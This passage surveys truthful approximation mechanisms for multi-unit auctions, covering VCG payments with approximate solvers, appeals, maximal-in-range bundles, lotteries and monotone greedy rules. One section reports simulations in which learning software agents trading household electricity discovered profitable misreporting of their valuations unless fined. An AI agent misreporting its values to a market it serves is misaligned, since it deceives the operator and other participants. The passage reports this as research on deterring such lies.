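For an error of 1 per cent and a W* of $1 million, this limit is about $9,900. A lie can gain the full limit, as it does in the rounding example (3.8 − 3.1 = 0.7) and the greedy example (17 − 16 = 1). The limit doesn't depend on how accurately the solver computes W̃_{−i}, because the bidder can't change that term, but errors in it still distort the payments.

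W*, which Kothari and colleagues write as V, is the welfare of the whole auction rather than the liar's own value, and it grows if rivals exaggerate their bids. A bidder whose units are worth $8,000 could therefore face a limit of $9,900 on the gain from lying. Nisan raises this objection to approximate truthfulness in general. Profits and payments are differences between totals, so a good approximation of each total doesn't give a good approximation of the difference.

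Kothari and colleagues take their result to mean that honest bidding is best for any bidder who doesn't care about amounts of this size. They also argue that bidders who know little about their rivals' bids will have little to gain from lying in practice. They give no upper bound on the welfare that could be lost when bidders manipulate, though they note that a useful lie has to improve the allocation as measured by the other bidders' reports.

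An auctioneer with a few minutes of computing time can make the limit much smaller. Suppose that 100 bidders list ten options each, that W* is $1 million, and that the auctioneer wants no lie to gain more than $50. This requires an ε of 0.005 per cent. The rounding scheme then needs about 2 × 10¹¹ steps, or a little over three minutes at a billion steps per second. The time is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the limit doubles the time. This defence is weak when a new auction starts every few seconds.

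### How hard it is to find a profitable lie

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction also has to find a profitable lie without seeing the other bids, and the same lie can increase its profit against some bids and reduce it against others. Suppose B had bid 7 for two units instead of 10 for three. With honest bids, the greedy solver would then give C one unit and A and B two each, for a total value of 18. Without C, the total would be 14, the same as A and B's combined value with C present, so C would pay nothing and make a profit of 4. If C hid its one-unit option, it would win nothing and lose that profit.

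Some researchers have looked for mechanisms in which finding a profitable lie is computationally hard. Nisan and Ronen reply that, as far as they know, these results show hardness only in the worst case, so profitable lies may be easy to find in typical auctions. Nisan adds that it is unclear how to define this protection sensibly, because different algorithms take different amounts of time on different inputs.

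To gain from lying, a bidder only needs a habit that pays on average, such as leaving out small options, and it can test habits easily if the same auction runs many times. Large traders also have a strong motive to look for weaknesses in payment rules. Eldridge and colleagues cite JP Morgan's exercise of market power in California's electricity market, which led to a $410 million settlement, as an example of how side-payments can encourage distorted offers. That case did not involve an approximate solver, but it suggests that complicated rules offer little protection when enough money is at stake.

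### Letting bidders correct the solver

A bidder can gain from lying only by improving the allocation, so the auctioneer can give bidders an honest way to improve it. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism uses this idea.

1. The auctioneer publishes the solver and a time limit.
2. Each bidder submits its valuation and, if it wishes, an appeal. An appeal is a program that takes all the reported valuations and returns altered ones with which the solver may do better.
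3. The auctioneer runs the solver on the reported valuations and on the output of each appeal. It measures every resulting allocation by the valuations as reported, not as altered, and chooses the best.
4. The auctioneer applies the VCG formula to the chosen allocation.

In the five-unit sale, C can report all its options and add an appeal that deletes its one-unit option before the solver runs. The solver finds a welfare of 16 with the reported bids and 17 with the altered ones, so the auctioneer gives two units to A and three to B. C wins nothing and pays nothing, just as if it had lied. If B had bid 7 for two units instead, the solver would find 18 with the reported bids and 14 with the altered ones, so the appeal would have no effect. The appeal therefore gives C the benefit of lying without the risk. C doesn't need to know the other bids, because the appeal runs on the auctioneer's computer.

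If all bidders are honest, the outcome is at least as good as the solver's own. Each appeal requires one extra run of the solver, plus the time the appeal itself takes.

The guarantee of honesty here is weaker than ordinary truthfulness. Nisan and Ronen call an action feasibly dominant if the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would have been better for it. They prove that if a bidder's ideas for lying come only from studying the solver, and the time limit is long enough, the bidder has a feasibly dominant action that includes an honest report. It can write an appeal that tries the lie it would otherwise have told and keeps the result only if it is better.

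The proof does not cover a bidder who knows what kinds of appeal its rivals tend to submit. Such a bidder might gain by misreporting its values to make those appeals work better. Nisan and Ronen suggest that bidders could also submit appeals that alter the input to other appeals, but leave this to later research. They state that nobody had tested the mechanism, and that experiments should check whether bidders are honest in it.

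A variant of the mechanism guarantees that honest bidders never lose money. The auctioneer runs the solver once more for each bidder, with that bidder left out, and keeps the best allocation found in any run. In the five-unit sale, this alone corrects the mistake, because the run without C finds the allocation worth 17. The payments are then 4 for A, 9 for B and nothing for C, the same as in the exact auction.

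The extra runs alone don't make lying unprofitable. In the rounding example, the solver reaches 3.1 with both bidders present or with either one alone. Without an appeal, an honest bidder still makes no profit, and the lie still gains 0.7.

### Fining detected lies

The auctioneer can also fine bidders directly for lying. Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, propose this for local markets in which software agents trade electricity between households every few minutes. Devices join and leave these markets too often for threats of punishment in later rounds to work well, so the fine applies in the same round as the lie.

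Suppose that the solver always reaches at least a fraction α of the best welfare, that the operator detects a lie with probability ρ, and that no single participant adds more than C to welfare. Shao and colleagues argue that a lie gains at most (1 − α)C, so a fine Π deters it if

$$\Pi > \frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{\rho}.$$

This limit on the gain appears to be too low. In the rounding example, α is 3.1/3.8, or about 0.82, and no bidder adds more than 3.1, so (1 − α)C is about 0.57, but a bidder gains 0.7 by lying. Replacing C with the best total welfare, 3.8, gives exactly 0.7, which agrees with the limit of Kothari and colleagues. The correction matters more in a large market. If total welfare is $1 million, no participant adds more than $10,000, α is 0.99 and ρ is 0.8, the original formula gives a fine of $125 and the corrected one gives $12,500.

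Shao and colleagues tested their rule on 12 simulated households whose agents learned to bid by trial and error. With a fixed fine, more than 90 per cent of the behaviour was honest, within a small tolerance, when α was at least 0.8, but the agents consistently learned to misreport when α was 0.6 or lower. In a borderline case, misreporting persisted when the fine was halved, and doubling the fine reliably led to honest bids. The experiments show that learning agents can find profitable lies without being told to look for them. The results are less informative about solvers like the greedy one, because the simulated solver computes the best allocation and then scales it down. Its errors therefore don't depend on the details of the bids, and no agent can correct them by hiding an option.

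To fine a bidder for lying, the operator must also be able to recognise a false valuation. An electricity market can compare a household's bid with readings from its battery and solar panels, though Shao and colleagues tolerate small deviations because these measurements are noisy. The seller of a billion bonds has no comparable way to check what 500 million of them are worth to a buyer.

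## Staying truthful by fixing the possible allocations in advance

A VCG auction can be truthful even if the auctioneer doesn't find the best of all possible allocations. The auctioneer can instead pick a smaller set of allocations before seeing any bids, and then find the exact best allocation within that set. An algorithm that does this is called maximal in range, and the set is its range. The range should be small enough to search quickly but varied enough to contain a good allocation whatever the bids are.

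### What the proof needs

Let R be the range. The auctioneer chooses the allocation x in R with the highest reported welfare and charges

$$p_i = W^R_{-i} - \sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x_j), \qquad W^R_{-i} = \max_{y\in R}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(y_j).$$

The earlier proof of truthfulness still holds when R replaces the set of all allocations. Bidder i's profit is still its true value plus the others' reported values in the chosen allocation, minus a term that it cannot influence. If bidder i reports honestly, the auctioneer picks the allocation in R that maximizes this profit. Any other report also leads to an allocation in R, so it cannot give a higher profit. As in the full auction, no payment is negative and no honest bidder loses money.

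The simplest useful range contains only the allocations that give all the units to one bidder. In the five-unit sale, the highest bids of A, B and C are 11, 10 and 9, so A wins everything and pays 10, as in a second-price auction for the whole supply. Bidding honestly is the best strategy, but welfare is only 11, compared with 17 for the best allocation. With n bidders, this range always achieves at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, because at least one bidder contributes that share of it in the best allocation.

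The greedy solver that made lying profitable in the same sale fails this test. It finds the allocation worth 17 when C hides an option, so that allocation is one of its possible outputs, but it misses that allocation when everyone is honest. Solvers that round the bidders' values fail in the same way. *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2006) points out that rounding the quantities is safe, because it removes the same allocations whatever the bids are.

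### Why no other solver works with VCG payments

The converse is also true, up to ties. Consider a mechanism that uses a deterministic allocation algorithm and charges each bidder an amount that does not depend on its own report, minus the others' total reported value for the chosen allocation. If this mechanism is truthful for all valuations that start at zero and never fall, then there is a fixed range R of allocations such that, for every set of bids, the algorithm's allocation has the same welfare as the best allocation in R. Nisan and Ronen proved this for auctions of different items, and Dobzinski and Nisan adapted the proof to identical units. The theorem does not restrict mechanisms that use other payment rules.

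The converse is harder to prove because truthfulness directly implies only that no single bidder can lead the algorithm to a better allocation by changing its report. There might still be a better allocation in R that the algorithm outputs only when several bidders change their reports together. Nisan and Ronen rule this out by moving from one set of bids to another in small steps.

Suppose a solver serves everyone whenever the supply is large enough. For any division of all the units, we can invent single-minded bidders who want exactly those quantities, and the solver has to serve them all. Its range therefore contains every complete division of the supply, so by the theorem, if it is truthful with VCG payments, it must always find the true optimum. A fast VCG-based auction therefore has to turn some bidders away even when there are enough units for all of them. Nisan and Ronen call solvers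 that do the equivalent in auctions of distinct items unreasonable and treat their theorem as bad news, but Dobzinski and Nisan use it as a method for building truthful auctions.

The auctioneer can also give bidders fixed weights and allocations fixed bonuses. It then chooses the allocation with the highest weighted sum of values plus bonus, and adjusts the payments to match. Suppose one item is for sale, and a large firm with weight 1 bids 10 while a small firm with weight 1.25 bids 9. The small firm's bid counts as 11.25, so it wins and pays 10/1.25 = 8, the lowest bid that would have won. A reserve price works as a bonus for allocations that leave units unsold. These rules, called affine maximisers, are truthful for the same reason as VCG.

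### Selling the supply in bundles

Dobzinski and Nisan turn this into a mechanism for any valuations. The auctioneer cuts the m units into n² equal bundles, where n is the number of bidders, and runs an exact VCG auction for the bundles. (If n² does not divide m, the leftover units form one extra, smaller bundle.)

Suppose three bidders compete for 90 units, which the auctioneer cuts into nine bundles of ten.

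| Bidder | Bid | Bundles needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 for 41 units | 5 |
| B | 18 for 45 units | 5 |
| C | 6 for 5 units | 1 |

A and B together need only 86 units, so the best allocation serves them both, for a welfare of 38. But they need ten bundles and there are only nine, so the best allocation of bundles serves A and C, for a welfare of 26. A pays 24 − 6 = 18 and C pays nothing.

B cannot gain by understating how many units it needs. If it claimed that 40 units were enough, it would win four bundles alongside A and pay 26 − 20 = 6 for 40 units that are worth nothing to it.

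The mechanism always achieves at least half of the best welfare. To see why, let j be the bidder who receives the most units in the best unrestricted allocation that hands out every unit. Bidder j receives at least m/n units.

- If j accounts for at least half of the welfare, give j the whole supply.
- If not, the other bidders account for more than half. Take away all of j's units and round every other bidder's quantity up to whole bundles. Each rounding takes fewer than m/n² extra units, so together they take fewer than m/n, and j's units cover them.

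Both allocations consist of whole bundles, so they are in the range, and the auctioneer picks an allocation at least as good as either. In the example, B receives the most units in the best allocation. Dropping B and rounding A up to 50 units gives a value of 20, more than half of 38.

The proof also explains the number n². With larger bundles, the units taken from j might not cover the rounding.

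With ten bidders and a billion units, the auctioneer asks each bidder for its value for 100 quantities and fills a table in about 50,000 steps. The number of bidders matters more than the number of units. A thousand bidders require a million bundles, and with black-box valuations, filling the table takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, or nearly six days at a billion steps per second. If each of the thousand bidders submits a step bid with ten options, filling the table takes about ten seconds.

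### Improvements that are safe and improvements that are not

An auctioneer with more computing time can divide every bundle into smaller ones. All the old allocations remain possible, so welfare cannot fall. With ten bidders and 10,000 bundles, the computation takes about half a second. The auctioneer can also try several bundle sizes and keep the best result, as long as it fixes the list of sizes in advance and computes the payments over the same list. This is the same as using one larger range. In the 90-unit sale, adding bundles of 15 would let A and B take three of them each, for the full welfare of 38.

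Repairing the allocation afterwards can break truthfulness. A needs only 41 of its 50 units, C needs 5 of its 10, and 30 units are unsold, so 44 units are spare. Suppose the auctioneer gives spare units to any loser whose whole request fits. B needs 45, so it still loses. Without C, however, the auctioneer would serve A first, find 49 spare units and serve B too, for a total of 38. C therefore pays 38 − 20 = 18 for units it values at 6, and would have done better to bid nothing. The auctioneer may keep units that a winner doesn't need, but it may not resell them, because reselling adds new allocations to the range without optimising over them.

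Payments can also go wrong if the auctioneer divides the supply again to compute each one. Suppose it leaves out C and divides the 90 units for two bidders, into four bundles of 22 and a remainder of 2. A then takes two bundles, B takes two and the remainder, and the total is 38. C again pays 18. Honesty is still C's best report, because no report from C changes the total of 38, but C loses 12 by taking part. The auctioneer should instead keep all nine bundles and set C's bid to zero when computing C's payment. Krysta, Telelis and Ventre (2015), in *Mechanisms for Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions with a Few Distinct Goods*, likewise compute the allocation and the payments with the same restricted algorithm, over a range defined independently of the bids.

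### Why half is the limit for black-box valuations

Even with two bidders, no VCG-based mechanism that learns valuations only by asking questions can guarantee more than half of the maximum welfare in polynomial time.

Suppose the range lacks some division of the supply that gives s units to bidder 1 and the other m − s to bidder 2, with both quantities above zero. Let bidder 1 value s or more units at 1, let bidder 2 value m − s or more units at 1, and let both value anything less at zero. The missing division has a welfare of 2, and every other allocation has at most 1. (If the missing division gives everything to one bidder, that bidder can want the whole supply or nothing, and welfare falls to zero.)

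A mechanism that guarantees more than half of the optimal welfare must therefore have every complete division in its range, so it has to find the optimum. Nisan and Segal showed that this takes at least m − 1 bits of answers from the bidders in the worst case, whatever questions the auctioneer asks. Their bound holds even for finding only the optimal welfare, so it also covers algorithms that match a maximal-in-range algorithm in welfare but break ties differently. Adding bidders who value nothing extends the proof to auctions with more bidders.

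The guarantee does not improve gradually as the range grows. In a sale of a billion units to two bidders, a range that is missing just one possible division has no better guarantee than a range that sells the units in four bundles. The guarantee concerns the worst possible bids, and the larger range would usually give higher welfare. Dobzinski and Nisan's bound also applies to randomised choices among VCG-based mechanisms, so drawing the range at random before the sale does not improve the guarantee either.

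Qiu and Weinberg report that in every setting studied before their work, maximal-in-range mechanisms had the best known guarantees of all deterministic truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication. A deterministic truthful mechanism with a different payment rule might still do better.

### Better guarantees when more is known about the bids

If bidders submit step bids, the auctioneer can get much closer to the optimum. Dobzinski and Nisan fix a whole number t and use a range in which up to t bidders may receive any quantities. The auctioneer divides the rest into (n − t)² equal bundles for the other bidders.

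To find the best allocation in this range, the auctioneer tries every group of up to t bidders with every combination of their listed options, and uses a small table to assign bundles to the other bidders. As in the knapsack translation, trying only the listed quantities still finds the best allocation, so the range stays fixed even though the search depends on the bids.

In the 90-unit sale with t = 1, A can receive exactly 41 units. The other 49 form four bundles of 12, with one unit left over. B takes all four bundles, and welfare is 38, the true optimum. A and B pay 6 each.

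The mechanism achieves at least 1 − 1/(t + 1) of the maximum welfare. To show this, we start from the best allocation and let the t bidders with the highest values keep their exact quantities. Among the rest, we drop the bidder with the most units and use those units to round the others up to whole bundles. The dropped bidder's value is no higher than that of any of the t bidders, so it is at most 1/(t + 1) of the total.

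Stronger guarantees quickly take much longer to compute. With 100 bidders and ten options each, a guarantee of two thirds (t = 2) requires about half a million tables of nine million steps each, which takes more than an hour at a billion steps per second. A guarantee of 90 per cent needs t = 9, for which there are about 1.9 × 10¹² groups of nine bidders, each with up to a billion combinations of options. The running time is polynomial for a fixed t, but it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

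This growth is unavoidable with VCG payments unless P = NP. If the range omits some complete division among n bidders, single-minded bidders who want exactly those quantities lose at least 1/n of the best welfare. For an error below 1/n, the range must therefore include every complete division, and optimising over all of them is NP-hard. A scheme with running time polynomial in 1/ε could set ε just below 1/n and solve this problem exactly in polynomial time.

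Dobzinski and Nisan also give a general way to extend a maximal-in-range algorithm from t bidders to any number of bidders. If the original algorithm achieves a share α of the best welfare, the extended one achieves at least α − 1/(t + 1). For piecewise-linear bids, the construction gives the same guarantee as for step bids.

The construction also guarantees more than half of the best total value for black-box valuations that are subadditive, meaning that two lots are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the range for a few bidders, every bidder but one receives a quantity from a list that grows by a constant factor, such as 4/3, and the last bidder receives the rest. The proof ranks the bidders by the units they receive in the best allocation and splits them into odd and even ranks. Some allocation in the range gives the more valuable group at least its full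 quantities and gives each bidder in the other group about half of its units, which are worth at least half as much. The freed units cover the rounding.

| Valuations | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | Limit for VCG-based mechanisms in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Any, as black boxes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive, as black boxes | Just under 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Step bids or piecewise-linear bids | 1 − 1/(t + 1) for any fixed t | Time cannot be polynomial in 1/ε unless P = NP |

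### Ranges made of lotteries

A range can contain lotteries over allocations as well as single allocations. The auctioneer chooses the lottery with the highest expected welfare and then draws an allocation from it. The proof of truthfulness still works with expected values in place of values, provided that bidders care only about their expected profit.

*On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) uses lotteries with two outcomes. Each lottery carries out a particular allocation with some probability, called its weight, and otherwise gives nobody anything. Every allocation has its own lottery, with a weight between 1 − ε and 1. The best allocation is among them, so the chosen lottery has an expected welfare of at least 1 − ε times the optimum. The argument that limited deterministic mechanisms to one half of the optimum does not apply here,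 because it required an allocation to be missing.

The weights are higher for round quantities, and this makes the search fast. Let 2^t be the largest power of two that divides every quantity in the allocation. Its weight is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1+2\delta)^t, \qquad \delta = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}{2\log_2 m+2},$$

with one more factor of 1 + 2δ if only one bidder receives anything. (The printed definition grants this factor when n − 1 bidders receive something, but the proofs need it when n − 1 receive nothing.)

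Suppose 1,024 units are for sale and ε is 10 per cent. Bidder 1 values 512 units at 100 and 513 at 150. Bidder 2 values 511 units at 100 and has no use for more.

| Units for bidders 1 and 2 | Weight | Welfare | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513 and 511 | 0.900 | 250 | 225.0 |
| 512 and 512 | 0.981 | 200 | 196.1 |
| 1,024 and 0 | 0.9995 | 150 | 149.9 |

The auctioneer chooses the allocation that gives 513 units to bidder 1 and 511 to bidder 2, which takes effect with probability 0.9. If bidder 1 valued 513 units at only 110, the allocation's expected welfare would be 189, and the auctioneer would sell 512 units to each bidder instead.

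This is why the auctioneer can ignore most quantities. A breakpoint is the smallest multiple of 2^t at which a bidder's value is at least (1 + δ)^k times its value for 2^t units, for some whole number k. Suppose that, in the best lottery, some bidder's quantity is more than n steps of 2^t above its last breakpoint. Rounding every bidder's quantity down to its last breakpoint lowers welfare by less than a factor of 1 + δ and frees enough units to round every odd multiple of 2^t up to an even one. All the quantities are then multiples of 2^(t+1), so the weight rises by a factor of at least 1 + 2δ. This more than offsets the loss in welfare, so the original lottery could not have been the best. The auctioneer therefore has to check only quantities close to breakpoints, and it can find the breakpoints by binary search.

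With many bidders, checking every combination of these quantities would take too long. Dobzinski and Dughmi instead merge the bidders in pairs, treat each pair as a single bidder whose value for k units is the best expected welfare the pair can get from them, and repeat until one group is left. Each merge has its own lottery, and a bidder receives its units only if the draw succeeds at every merge that includes it. With eight bidders, each bidder faces three draws, and a loss of at most ε/3 in each keeps the total loss below ε. The paper's formula allows slightly more loss per draw, so with eight bidders and an ε of 10 per cent it guarantees 89.8 per cent instead of 90. The running time is polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε. Unless P = NP, no deterministic VCG-based mechanism can match this running time and guarantee, even for step bids.

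The payments are VCG payments computed from expected values. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have an expected value of 99.95 from a lottery for the whole supply. With bidder 1 present, bidder 2's expected value is 90, so bidder 1 owes 9.95. To avoid charging for units that never arrive, the auctioneer can collect 9.95/0.9 ≈ 11.06 if the allocation takes effect and nothing otherwise.

The seller must accept the empty outcome when it comes up. If it reran the sale, bidders would expect a second chance, and the weights would no longer discount anything. Most sellers of a billion bonds would not want even a 1 per cent chance of selling none.

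### Truthful on average or truthful for every draw

Dobzinski and Dughmi's mechanism is truthful in expectation, meaning that bidding honestly maximises a bidder's average profit over the auctioneer's random draws. A universally truthful mechanism picks at random from deterministic mechanisms that are each truthful, so bidding honestly is best even for a bidder who knows the draw in advance.

The lottery for 1,024 units shows the difference. Suppose the auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 1 and carries out the chosen allocation only if the number is below that allocation's weight. If bidder 1 finds out that the number is 0.95, it knows that the allocation of 513 and 511 units will fail. It can then claim that 513 units are worth no more to it than 512. The auctioneer chooses 512 units each, which has a weight of 0.981, and the sale goes through. Bidder 1 gets units worth 100 to it for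 about 2, whereas it would have got nothing if it had bid truthfully.

A risk-averse bidder who knows nothing about the draw might tell the same lie, because it prefers a 98 per cent chance of 512 units to a 90 per cent chance of 513. Universal truthfulness removes the incentive for both kinds of lie.

Vöcking's *A universally-truthful approximation scheme for multi-unit auctions* (2019) gives a universally truthful mechanism for identical units with any valuations. It comes within a factor of 1 − ε of the best welfare, but its running time is polynomial only for a fixed ε, so it is slower than Dobzinski and Dughmi's mechanism. Each of the deterministic mechanisms it draws from uses a separate affine maximiser for every bidder, so different bidders' payments can come from different optimisations. These mechanisms are neither maximal in range nor affine maximisers themselves, which is how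 Vöcking's mechanism avoids the limit of one half. Nisan notes that only its truthfulness holds for every draw, while the welfare guarantee is probabilistic.

Dobzinski and Dughmi prove that universal truthfulness can require far more communication than their lottery mechanism does. In their setting, there are two bidders, and the auctioneer must either keep all m units or sell all of them, with at least one going to each bidder. Any universally truthful mechanism that guarantees more than half of the optimal welfare by a fixed margin then needs communication exponential in the number of digits of m, whereas a version of their lottery mechanism still guarantees a 1 − ε fraction. They invented this restriction for the proof, and it does not apply to ordinary sales, where Vöcking's mechanism works.

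### An auction that considers only some schedules

*Inference Auctions* restricts the range for a different reason. It concerns a company that runs a language model and has more requests waiting than its computers can serve at once. Users bid for earlier service, and a request's value rises in proportion to the share of the queue it overtakes. The best order is easy to find because it serves the highest bids first.

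That order would waste computing time. Requests that begin with the same text can share stored results in the computer's cache if the company serves them close together. The auction therefore considers only schedules that finish one group of requests with a common beginning before starting the next, and that do the same for smaller groups inside it. In the best of these schedules, the company serves the groups in order of average bid and follows the same rule within each group.

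The restriction loses at most half of the welfare. The reverse of any allowed schedule is also allowed. A request that overtakes 30 per cent of the queue in one schedule overtakes 70 per cent in its reverse, so the welfare of the two schedules adds up to the sum of all the bids. One of them must reach at least half of that sum, and no schedule can exceed the sum.

The measured loss was smaller. In tests with 1,024 queued requests on a single graphics processor, welfare was 19 to 22 per cent lower than when the highest bids were served first. Serving the highest bids first made the average wait for a response up to 12 times as long. When the cache was large enough to hold everything, the restriction did not increase speed and still reduced welfare by 20 per cent. The bids were synthetic and assumed to be honest, so the tests provide no evidence about whether real users would bid honestly.

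The paper's argument for honest bidding is sound. It requires a scheduling rule that maximises reported welfare over a fixed set of feasible outcomes, not merely one that produces good schedules. The paper proves that ordering by average bid achieves this maximum, then uses the identity between a user's profit and total welfare. Removing a user's requests would change the set of feasible outcomes, so the payment rule sets the user's bids to zero instead.

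But the set of schedules depends on the text of the requests, which users write. The proof covers lies about values but not changes to the requests. Suppose X bids 8 and Y bids 0 for requests with the same beginning, and Z bids 5 for an unrelated one. X and Y's group has an average bid of 4, so Z goes first and X second. X goes ahead of half of the other requests, pays nothing and makes a profit of 4. If X puts a few random words at the start of its request, it forms its own group with an average of 8 and goes first. It then pays 2.50 for service worth 8, a profit of 5.50. X would lose the benefit of the shared cache, which may deter it when the common text is long.

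## Truthful rules that do not use VCG payments

With VCG payments, a solver that sometimes misses the best allocation in its range gives some bidder a reason to lie. A different payment rule works with many more solvers, provided every bidder is single-minded. *Approximation in Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an airline selling seats to parties of different sizes. A party of four has no use for three seats, so its bid needs only a quantity and a value. With such bids, a fast deterministic auction can be truthful and get as close to the best welfare as the auctioneer likes. If bidders can have arbitrary valuations, nobody knows whether such an auction can guarantee even slightly more than half of the best welfare.

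### Monotone rules and critical payments

Suppose each winner receives exactly the quantity it asked for, and losers receive and pay nothing. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner still wins after offering more money or asking for fewer units while the other bids stay the same. A winner's critical payment is the lowest value it could have bid and still won its quantity. Nisan shows that an auction for single-minded bidders is truthful exactly when its allocation rule is monotone and it charges winners their critical payments.

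To prove that these conditions are sufficient, we fix the other bids and write c(k) for the critical payment for k units. Under a monotone rule, any value that wins a larger quantity also wins a smaller one, so c(k) never falls as k rises. Suppose a bidder needs k units and values them at v.

- If it asks for fewer than k units, it gets nothing it can use, so its profit is at most zero.
- If it asks for k′ ≥ k units and wins, it pays c(k′), which is at least c(k). Its profit is at most v − c(k).

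A bidder can therefore earn at most v − c(k) or zero, whichever is larger. Bidding honestly earns this maximum, because the bid wins when v is above c(k) and loses when v is below it.

No payments can make a non-monotone rule truthful. Suppose a bid of v wins but a higher bid of v′ for the same units loses. A bidder whose value is v pays at most v when it wins, since otherwise it would rather lose. A bidder whose value is v′ could therefore gain at least v′ − v by bidding v.

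An exact solver is monotone, and its critical payments equal the VCG payments. With other solvers, the critical and VCG payments can differ widely. In the earlier sale of 10 units, one bidder offers 7 for six units and two others each offer 5 for five units. If the auctioneer serves bidders in order of price per unit, highest first, the first bidder wins, although the other two offer 10 in total. Under the VCG formula it would pay 10 for units it values at 7. Its critical payment is 6, because at any higher bid it still offers the most per unit.

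### A greedy rule that keeps half the welfare

Serving bidders by price per unit can go badly wrong on its own. If one bidder offers 2 for one unit and another offers 100 for all 100 units, the auctioneer serves the small bidder and has to turn the large one away. One more step fixes this:

1. Delete bids for more than m units and sort the rest by value per unit.
2. Go down the list and accept every bid that fits into the remaining supply.
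3. If the highest single bid is worth more than all the accepted bids together, sell to that bidder alone.

This rule always achieves at least half of the best welfare. The first bid that doesn't fit and the bids above it are together for more than m units, at the highest prices per unit on offer, so they are worth at least as much as the best allocation. The bid that didn't fit is worth no more than the highest bid. The accepted bids plus the highest bid are therefore worth at least the best welfare, and the larger of these two amounts is at least half of it. If every bid fits, the auctioneer accepts them all, which is optimal.

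The rule is also monotone. Suppose a bidder who wins in step 2 raises its bid. It moves up the list, but the auctioneer accepts the same set of bids, since they all fit together. Their total rises by the full increase and the highest bid rises by no more than that, so the outcome of step 3 does not change. If the bidder asks for fewer units, the auctioneer may accept a bid it previously rejected. That bid was too large for the units left at the time, and it offers at least as much per unit as every bid accepted after it, so the total cannot fall. A bidder who wins only in step 3 and raises its bid either joins the accepted set or leaves that set as it was, and wins in both cases.

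Mu'alem and Nisan's *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (2002) developed techniques of this kind for bidders whose private information is a single value, and obtained a truthful auction with the same guarantee of one half. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen remark that a mechanism with a guarantee of 50 per cent might well reach 90 per cent on typical bids.

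### Why rounding is not monotone

The rounding scheme for the knapsack problem gets much closer to the optimum, but it is not monotone. It rounds every value down to a multiple of δ = ε·v_max/n, where v_max is the highest bid, so the highest bidder can change how every value is rounded by changing their own bid.

Nisan gives an example with 12 units and seven bidders. Three bidders each offer 7 for four units, and the other four each offer 5.9 for three units. With ε = 1, δ is 1. The rounded total is 21 for the three large requests and 4 × 5 = 20 for the four small ones, so the large requests win.

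Suppose one of the three winners raises its bid to 7.1, which raises δ to about 1.014. The bid of 7.1 counts as seven multiples of δ, but the other two bids of 7 now count as only six each. The three large requests total 19 multiples and the four small ones still total 20, so the bidder loses because it raised its bid. A bidder whose true value is 7.1 would therefore do better to bid 7.

The rule would be monotone if δ were fixed before the sale, but no fixed δ suits every sale. For example, if all the bids are below δ, they all round to zero.

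### Rounding at every scale

Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011), in *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design*, solved this with a general method that turns pseudo-polynomial algorithms into monotone approximation schemes. For identical units, it tries many values of δ:

1. For every δ that is a power of two, round each value down to a multiple of δ, and count any value above 2n/ε multiples as 2n/ε multiples. Find the allocation with the highest rounded total.
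2. Among the allocations for all these scales, choose the one with the highest rounded total.
3. Charge critical payments.

(Nisan's version limits values to n/ε multiples, and the argument below then gives a loss of up to 2ε.) In the 12-unit sale, the limit is 14 multiples.

| Scale δ | Rounded total of the three large requests | Rounded total of the four small requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
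| 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 21 | **22** |
| 1/4 | 10.5 | 14 |

The highest total is 22, so the four small requests win, and this is also the true optimum. Raising one bid from 7 to 7.1 no longer changes anything. Each winner pays 5 if the auctioneer breaks ties against it, compared with 3.30 in an exact VCG auction.

There are infinitely many powers of two, but only a few can affect the result. If δ is above v_max, every value rounds to zero. If δ is below ε·v_max/(4n²), the limit on multiples keeps the total below v_max/2, which is less than the total from using the largest power of two up to v_max. The auctioneer can therefore skip all these scales and still get the same result as trying every power of two, whatever the bids are.

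Picking the best result of several monotone rules gives a monotone rule here, though this isn't true in general. When a bidder raises its bid, the rounded totals can rise only for allocations in which that bidder wins. So if one of those allocations had the highest total over all scales before, one of them still does. Asking for fewer units only adds possible allocations in which the bidder wins.

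The scheme is accurate because some power of two, δ, lies between ε·v_max/(2n) and ε·v_max/n. At that scale no value exceeds the limit, and rounding loses at most nδ ≤ ε·v_max, so the optimal allocation has a rounded total of at least (1 − ε) times the best welfare. The auctioneer's chosen allocation has a rounded total at least that high, and its true welfare is at least its rounded total.

With 100 bidders and an error of 1 per cent, filling the table for each scale takes about 2 × 10⁸ steps. There are about 22 scales, so the allocation takes between four and five seconds at a billion steps per second. Nisan finds each payment by binary search, which takes about 30 more runs per winner for bids of up to $3 million in whole cents. The two sets of tables from the exact method make these extra runs unnecessary. Let B be the highest rounded total at any scale without the winner, and let A_δ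 be the highest rounded total that the others can reach at scale δ with the units that this winner leaves them. The bidder wins if its rounded value is above B − A_δ at some scale, so the auctioneer can calculate the lowest winning value directly.

*On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings* (2023) gives another monotone scheme, which rounds to powers of 4, and extends the idea to some bidders who want several quantities. The extension requires that a bidder's possible valuations can be ranked so that a higher-ranked valuation puts at least as much value on every additional unit. An advertiser meets this condition if its advertisement sizes and click rates are public and its only secret is how much a click is worth to it.

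### What changes with two options

The proof for the repaired scheme relies on a single-minded bidder either winning or losing. A bidder with two options can also win the one it prefers less, and then even rounding at one fixed scale breaks truthfulness.

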